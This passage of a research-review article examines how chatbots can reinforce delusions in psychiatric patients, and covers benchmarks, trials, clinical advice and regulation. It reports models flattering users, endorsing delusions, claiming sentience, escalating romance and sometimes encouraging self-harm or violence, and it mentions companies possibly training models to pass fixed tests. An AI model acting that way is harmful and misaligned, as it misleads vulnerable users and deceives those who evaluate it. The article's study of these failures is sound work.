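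A chatbot can give good advice for a bad reason. Given 50 turns of earlier conversation, Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but because they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A patient who accepted this reason might stop taking them if he decided that they made the glitches harder to see.

The differences between the two groups of models are large enough to be convincing for this conversation, but the researchers used only one conversation, with one invented man. They collected a single reply for each combination of model, message and history, and one person scored most of the replies. The models also had to continue from replies that GPT-5.0 had written, and GPT-5.2 Instant apologised for some of these. In ordinary use, GPT-5.2 Instant might have challenged Lee much earlier and never reached that point.

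### How early a chatbot raises the possibility of illness

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) looked at how soon models respond to warning signs. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month, from a stressed, isolated man who was sleeping badly and becoming suspicious of technology. Four psychology students rated every reply.

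Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the man's experiences in clinical terms on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Claude Sonnet 4's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so on day 6, so a company can change this behaviour greatly between versions.

The chatbots did not always advise the man to take a break from them, even when they described the problem. GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently using clinical terms by day 21 but never told him to step away from the conversation. Instead, it offered explanations and reassurance and presented itself as his helper. Claude Haiku 4.5 told him to step away on 28 of the 30 days.

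It isn't clear which approach would be better for a patient. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 medicalised the man's experiences too early. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, which Østergaard co-wrote, warns against assuming that a chatbot can safely end a conversation abruptly. People who stop psychotherapy early tend to do worse, although this may be partly because people doing badly are more likely to stop. The fixed script could not help settle the question, because the man's next message was the same whatever the chatbot had told him the day before.

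### Chat logs from people who became deluded

Invented users may behave differently from real ones. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some had answered a public survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. About 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o.

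There were too many messages to read one by one, so the researchers had an AI model label them and checked a sample of 560 labels. The model's labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9 per cent of the time. It made more mistakes on some sensitive topics. Of the 133 user messages it labelled as violent, the researchers confirmed only 82.

By these labels, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to also express it within the next three messages.

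Conversations also tended to run more than twice as long after romantic messages as they did without them. The messages may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have both written romantic messages and stayed longer.

In the logs, chatbots clearly failed some users in a crisis. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help 56.4 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9 per cent of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide. For messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged it, 33.3 and 17 per cent. The lower figure may be a mix-up, because chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases.

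These logs show, in far more detail than hospital notes could, that the kind of exchange Østergaard feared has happened to real people. They can't show how common it is, because the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so all 19 users had such signs. The researchers also had no logs from people who came to no harm. Some of the behaviour they classed as sycophantic, such as summarising what the user has just said, is ordinary in harmless conversations.

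Moore and colleagues had no medical records for these users, so they could not tell who had been ill before. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) try to work out how users and chatbots influence each other, using a statistical model of how that influence builds up and fades over a conversation.

### Have newer models improved?

The logs also provide a harder test for newer models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (August 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, replayed them to a range of models and had GPT-5.1 grade the new replies. One of their measures covers delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing an implausible belief, claiming to be sentient or claiming abilities the chatbot doesn't have.

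| Model | Rate of delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% |

The rate in the original conversations was 86.2 per cent, but this is a misleading baseline because the researchers deliberately picked passages where the chatbot behaved badly. Almost any second attempt would look better, and GPT-4o itself scored only 50.3 per cent when they ran it again. The fairest estimate of OpenAI's progress is therefore the fall from 50.3 to 15.6 per cent, or about two thirds.

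The share of replies that facilitated harm also fell, from 6.7 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 1 per cent with GPT-5.4. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. The Danish notes end in June 2025, and the problem has shrunk considerably in ChatGPT since then.

In September 2025, GPT-5.0 Instant was still helping "Lee" build his delusion. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes OpenAI's own tests, which suggest that the company improved GPT-5 over the following weeks. In conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was steadier.

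Other companies' models have not all improved. Grok 4.20 did little better than the original conversations, and newer or larger models in the same family were not always safer. In a separate category for expressions of attachment to the user, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0 per cent, against 13.6 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely went along with delusions, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 per cent of the cases where it should have, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

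DelusionEval and the test with "Lee" seem to give conflicting results on long conversations. With more history, GPT-5.2 Instant became safer in the Lee test, while GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-related behaviour in DelusionEval. But Nicholls and colleagues started the Lee test with no history, and most of GPT-5.2's improvement came with the first 50 turns. In DelusionEval, the models already had up to 20 messages before the researchers added more. A little history may therefore help a chatbot spot a problem, while a lot may make it more likely to go along with the delusion. Lee's delusion was also unusually obvious, and real conversations may give fewer clear signals.

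Longer conversation histories also made models worse at responding to suicidal users. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent.

The scores are approximate. GPT-5.1 graded the replies with the same instructions that had produced the labelling errors in the chat-log study. It is also an OpenAI model, and some of the replies came from other OpenAI models. The researchers used the developer interface rather than the ChatGPT app, which may have hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of 56 conversations, compares the interface with the app because most safety tests leave out the apps people use. DelusionEval covers models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have released newer ones since.

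### How even a rational user can be misled

The woman with the delivery vans mistook a chatbot's automatic agreement for evidence. If each reply doubled the odds she gave a belief, even one that started at 1 per cent would pass 50 per cent after seven replies (odds of 128 to 99).

Chandra and colleagues used a computer simulation to ask whether a user who reasons perfectly from what she knows could still go wrong. Their imaginary user starts out undecided between a true and a false belief, at 50 per cent each. In every round:

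1. She states an opinion. The more strongly she holds a belief, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, and makes something up if it has to.
4. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule.

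At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds that the false belief is true by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). To go from 50 per cent to 99 per cent sure of it, she needs 12 more replies in its favour than against it. This happens in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in about half of those with one that is always sycophantic, because that chatbot keeps supporting whichever opinion she voices first. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies causes this significantly more often than an impartial one.

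Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from making things up. This helped, but a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead the user by reporting only the true facts that supported her belief. For example, it could give the woman with the delivery vans a list of every known case of surveillance from a parked van and leave out how many vans deliver parcels.

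The second remedy, telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and letting her work out how often, also helped. If the chatbot invented evidence very often, she noticed that it always agreed with her and stopped trusting it. At moderate levels of sycophancy, she was still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot. With both remedies, the risk was lower than for a user who had no warning, but it did not disappear. A warned user did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things than with one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

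The simulation can't show how often people are misled like this, because the researchers chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them in real people. The simulated user also learns about the question only from the chatbot. That may be roughly right for someone who has withdrawn from family and friends, but most people have other sources.

### From a bad reply to an ill patient

Most of these tests measured what chatbots write, not how it affects the person who reads it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) went further by having chatbots talk to simulated users whose language could become more delusional over time. When the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the user's language was, that language escalated much less. This suggests that changing the chatbot can alter the course of a conversation, but a simulated user has no illness that could get better or worse.

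The best experimental evidence from real people concerns everyday disagreements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again, and this same preference produces sycophancy in training.

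These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a belief. But the participants were not psychiatric patients, and being too sure about an argument with a friend is very different from having a delusion. Agreement might have a much larger effect on someone who is becoming psychotic, or hardly any if he is already so convinced that he would take any reply as support.

Researchers cannot judge a patient's condition from a transcript. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Østergaard and his co-authors point out that two people can write much the same thing when one is calm and open to other explanations and the other is agitated and certain. Some of the patients at highest risk also say the least. The team therefore wants researchers to ask people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly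 they want to continue, and then to find out how they slept that night.

The notes in the Aarhus study describe patients' symptoms but seldom what the chatbot wrote to them. A Danish patient with beliefs similar to those of "Lee" could have read replies like GPT-4o's in 2024 or 2025, but those replies don't show whether any of the study's 11 patients with delusions read something similar, or whether it made them worse.

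## What should patients, clinicians and regulators do?

Olsen and her co-authors write that some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less, or not at all. Østergaard also wants psychiatric staff to talk to patients about chatbots and governments to regulate them. Asking a patient about ChatGPT takes a few minutes and is worthwhile even if chatbots harm very few people, but a law that restricts a product with hundreds of millions of users needs stronger evidence than 38 ambiguous cases.

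### Advice for patients

Østergaard told Aarhus University that chatbot use is risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and urged them to be cautious. He has also suggested that people with a family history of such illness be very careful, and that psychiatric services include this advice in what they teach patients and relatives.

Caution is reasonable even though the hospital records can't prove that chatbots are risky for these patients. A manic episode can lead someone to lose a job, their savings or a marriage, while giving up late-night chats is usually a small sacrifice. If 100 patients with bipolar disorder stopped using chatbots at night and this prevented one episode a year, most of them would probably think it worthwhile. The argument is weaker for people who only have a family history, because there are many more of them, most will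 never become psychotic, and neither the Danish nor the Tennessee researchers studied them as a group.

Some patients would lose more than others by stopping altogether. A few of the 32 patients with apparently constructive use had turned to a chatbot because they were lonely, and a man with schizophrenia who uses ChatGPT to write to his landlord has little reason to stop. The case reports give patients better reasons to avoid particular uses: talking to a chatbot through the night, asking it whether a frightening or thrilling idea is true, and letting it decide whether they should take prescribed medicine.

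The London man who took magic mushrooms did all three. According to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, he even asked ChatGPT whether its answers were correct, and it replied that they were "correct for your situation" and rooted in "real psychological science". His partner, who had accompanied him to the emergency department, would have been a better person to ask. He later described the conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply".

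For patients with other illnesses, the uses to avoid are different. Someone with OCD might agree with a therapist not to ask a chatbot for reassurance, and someone with anorexia might agree not to ask it about calories. All this advice rests on case reports and reasoning, not on trials in which patients reduced their chatbot use.

People who are becoming psychotic often don't realise it, so the best time to make a plan is while they are well. A woman with bipolar disorder could agree with her sister that after two nights of little sleep she will stop using the chatbot and ring the clinic. Shah and Morrin, the psychiatrists who reported the London case, suggest including safe AI use in relapse prevention plans.

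### Can a chatbot treat mental illness?

The possible benefits matter too, because a patient who stops using a chatbot might lose something that helps. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025) used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The 106 who used Therabot for four weeks had a greater fall in symptoms of depression and anxiety than the 104 in the control group, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors.

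Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives a more striking figure, an average fall of 51 per cent in symptoms of depression. But that figure compares Therabot's users with themselves before the trial. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway, so the difference from the control group is a better measure of the benefit.

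A larger trial in Israel tested Kai, a chatbot that combines several kinds of therapy. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 977 distressed university students to Kai, in-person group therapy or a waiting list (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, 2026). After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored about two points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than either of the other groups.

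More than half of that advantage came from the other groups getting worse. Average anxiety scores fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai, but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in group therapy and on the waiting list. Kai would still be useful if it kept students from becoming more anxious during a stressful term. But group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting, so Kai's better result doesn't show that it can match an effective therapist.

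Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes very similar results for 995 students, from a paper in *JAMA Network Open*. The two papers share a lead author, chatbot and design, so they may well cover some of the same students and shouldn't count as two separate successes. In both, the students rated their own symptoms, and about 35 per cent had dropped out by the follow-up three months later.

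Students who were very lonely used Kai about twice as much as those who were not, and the extra use statistically accounted for their greater improvement in anxiety. Loneliness also appears in several of the case reports, where heavy use accompanied delusions. The outcomes may have differed because of the users' vulnerability or because of the product. Kai's software flagged signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians to review, which is more supervision than patients can expect when they confide in an ordinary chatbot.

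Few trials have tested the products that patients mostly use. One exception is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), in which Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires only. They found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety. But with about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

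In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, researchers offered Wysa, an older kind of therapy chatbot, to patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Only 76 of the 625 people they invited entered the trial, and 30 of those dropped out. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the whole change to the chatbot.

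*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, in which generative chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect. Among the Israeli students, whose depression scores had a standard deviation of about 5 at the start, that would be about one point on a 27-point scale. Even this result was compatible with no effect under a stricter statistical method. The reduction in anxiety was not statistically significant. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias.

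Any benefit may also be brief. The guide for primary care doctors cites an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials in which small improvements had largely disappeared three months later. Yesil, in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026), reports on a trial in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among pregnant women and new mothers over a year. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026), examined 14 earlier reviews and considered the evidence inconclusive, partly because few researchers had compared chatbots with ordinary therapy.

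Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "not impressed by the trials conducted so far" and that chatbots need controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments. He didn't give detailed reasons there, but the existing trials have several weaknesses. Most are short, many compare the chatbot with a waiting list or an information leaflet, and companies sponsored several of them.

The trials provide the least evidence about the patients Østergaard worries about most. Shoshani and colleagues excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders and anyone already in psychotherapy, which would rule out many patients of a service like the one in Aarhus. Heinz and colleagues recruited people for depression, anxiety and eating problems, not schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so a chatbot that helps an anxious student could still be bad for someone with mania.

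Researchers also reported little about safety, and the trials were too small to detect rare harms. Even if none of Kai's 329 users had become psychotic, the risk could still be as high as about 1 per cent (3 ÷ 329). An expert commentary cited in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* recommends that people with serious mental illness use generative AI only as an addition to treatment, under a clinician's supervision. That seems sensible until researchers have tested generative AI in these patients.

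### What clinicians should ask

Østergaard's advice that clinicians discuss chatbots with their patients is the easiest recommendation to defend, because it holds even if chatbots rarely cause illness. A clinician who finds out that a patient has written to ChatGPT every night for six weeks learns about the patient's sleep, loneliness and beliefs, whatever effect the chatbot has had.

Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, organise the conversation under five headings, whose initials spell AWARE:

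| Heading | What to ask | Possible concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which products, how often, and what personal information do you share? | very heavy use, or sharing private details about other people |
| Why | What do you use it for, and why do you prefer it? | seeking reassurance, or replacing human company |
| Attachment | Do you feel understood by it? Do you rely on it emotionally? | dependence |
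| Reality and risk | Has it changed your beliefs or decisions about treatment? Have you discussed suicide with it? | stronger delusions, unsafe advice or refusing treatment |
| Effect on functioning | Has it affected your sleep, work or relationships? | withdrawal or poor sleep, though the effect may also be good |

One of their more useful questions is about times when AI responded to the patient's beliefs differently from other people. The woman with the delivery vans might answer that her friends thought nothing of them, but the chatbot took her seriously. A clinician would learn more from that answer than from the number of hours she had spent online.

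Hudon and colleagues also consider a note that says only "uses ChatGPT" almost useless. They recommend recording how long the patient uses it each day and for what, whether it has influenced important beliefs or treatment decisions, and how it affects daily life. If the Danish staff had written such notes, the two readers would have had to guess far less.

AWARE is a teaching aid based on the literature and its creators' judgement. Nobody has validated it, and its creators warn against using it as a screening test or to assess suicide risk. They also don't expect clinicians to ask every patient every question. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise lecture notes, for example, needs little follow-up.

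The way clinicians ask about chatbot use may matter as much as the questions themselves, because a patient who expects a lecture will probably say less. *The Parallel Consultation* describes an approach in which clinicians treat chatbot use as normal, discuss its benefits before any concerns, and invite patients to bring in their prompts and the chatbot's answers. The review also notes that young Americans who had used chatbots for mental health advice were more likely than others to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so doctors have opportunities to ask.

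In August 2026, the review *The Parallel Consultation* reported that clinicians did not yet routinely ask patients entering care about chatbot use, and it called on professional societies to develop guidelines. It classes current advice, from patient education to restricting use, as expert opinion not yet shown to improve outcomes. Asking about chatbot use takes little effort, so services could start without waiting for that evidence. They could also check whether asking helps, for example by introducing the question in some clinics a few months before others.

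### Restricting chatbots during acute illness

Taking a chatbot away from a patient is a more serious step than asking about it. In the London case, the man's family first restricted his laptop access, and the hospital then added "no ChatGPT" to his care plan. Staff treated this much like reducing noise or giving his day more structure. They also taught him about the limits of health information from AI.

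Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the ban limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They consider it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about using the chatbot, which was apparently reinforcing his beliefs and had contradicted medical advice. The hospital set a time limit on the ban and kept it under review. When he went home, the ban stayed in his care plan with his consent.

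One recommendation is to explore a "digital safety care plan" with patients in acute psychosis where there is a clinical reason for one. There is little evidence that such a plan works, since the ban was only one of several changes during this patient's recovery. The plan could also backfire. The man in *Rolling Stone*'s report believed that OpenAI had cut him off from "Juliet", and a patient like him might see a hospital ban as part of the same plot. Explaining the plan in advance and leaving the patient other ways to reach family and friends might reduce that risk.

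A ban makes most sense for a patient who is awake all night with a chatbot or is refusing treatment on its advice. It makes much less sense for a whole ward, because one patient may use the same program to translate what the nurses say, and another may respond to the ban by keeping quiet about what he does on his phone.

### What companies have changed

Psychiatrists were accusing AI companies of neglect before the Aarhus study appeared. In early October 2025, Psychiatric Times published the accusation that the companies had excluded mental health professionals from training chatbots, fought outside regulation and failed to monitor or openly report harms.

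Later that month, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the type of problem. It had also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

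Independent tests of later versions of ChatGPT also show a large improvement, so the changes were more than public relations. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the measurements and chose what to publish. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its own experts found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest. Other companies have made less progress, and OpenAI's announcement does not require them to make similar changes.

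Safeguards can also drive people away. *The Parallel Consultation* cites interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support, some of whom felt rejected when a safety message interrupted them at their lowest point. One began to censor their own messages. A company could then record fewer alarming messages even though no user was safer.

### Lawsuits

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific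 protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

These allegations add no medical evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. But the states may not have to settle that question to win. Showing that a company misdescribed its product could be easier than showing that the product made a particular person ill. The suits may also make internal test results and chat logs public, which would help researchers whoever wins.

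Courts act only after someone claims to have been harmed, and a settlement may bind only one company. Østergaard wants governments to act earlier.

### Safety tests before release

Østergaard wants legislation that would require generative chatbots to pass thorough "psychological safety tests" before they go on sale. He told Aarhus University that companies now decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough, which he called "simply too risky". He compares the situation with that of social media, which spread around the world for 20 years before countries began to regulate its effects on young people's mental health.

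The comparison with social media is a good argument against waiting for perfect evidence, but it doesn't show which rules would work. It also understates how much easier it is for regulators to test chatbots before launch. What a teenager sees on social media depends on millions of other users, so nobody could have tested it fully in advance. But a regulator can send a chatbot the messages a manic patient might write, and read the replies before any real patient uses it.

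Such a test would have to include long conversations because, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues, risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Testers could run conversations of different lengths with simulated users who have delusions, mania, OCD or an eating disorder. Clinicians could then rate the replies without knowing which company made the chatbot.

European law does not go this far. Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies directly in Denmark, has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as a disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Some patients might argue that a sycophantic chatbot does this, but they would have to show that the chatbot distorted their behaviour and that this distortion caused the harm, a problem that also runs through the Aarhus study.

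From August 2026, the Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. This would do little for the patients in the case reports, most of whom knew they were writing to a machine. Companies with the most powerful general models must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those to public health and safety. None of these rules explicitly requires a chatbot to pass a test with simulated psychotic or manic users before release.

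EU rules on medical devices are stricter, but they depend on the purpose the manufacturer gives its product. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression has to show that it is safe and performs as intended, but a company that sells a general assistant does not, even if many users regularly talk to it about their depression. A therapy chatbot supervised by clinicians can therefore face stricter rules than a general assistant used without supervision.

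### The case against strict rules

The weak causal evidence gives opponents of strict regulation a strong argument against banning chatbots for everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis. If chatbots mostly supply the content of delusions that patients would have had anyway, restrictions would inconvenience many people and prevent little illness. This argument is much weaker against testing chatbots, because the case for testing doesn't depend on the 38 Danish patients. Researchers have already seen a chatbot help an invented user cut off his family, and companies should fix such behavior without waiting for a hospital study.

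Opponents can also argue that rules would deprive people of support they value, particularly where a human therapist is expensive or has a long waiting list. A cautious company might respond to a strict law by having its chatbot refuse to discuss mental health at all. False alarms would be another problem, because a safeguard that wrongly interrupted 1 per cent of 900 million weekly users would disturb nine million people a week. But the therapeutic benefits are also uncertain, so it would be inconsistent to demand proof of harm and not of benefit. The best results come from purpose-built products like Therabot and Kai.

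The hardest objection to answer is that companies can change a chatbot's behaviour within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A regulator that took a year to approve each version could keep patients on an older, worse model. If the tests were public and never changed, companies could also train their chatbots to pass them without making the chatbots safer in other conversations.

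A lighter rule would avoid much of this. It could require companies to run a standard set of long conversations before every major update, publish the results and let an independent body repeat the tests with conversations the companies had not seen. Companies would also have to report serious incidents after release, much as drug companies report side effects. Some current models already do well in such tests, so the requirement would be possible to meet, and it would fall hardest on companies whose chatbots still agree with almost anything. A required test for sycophancy might also have stopped the release of the GPT-4o update.
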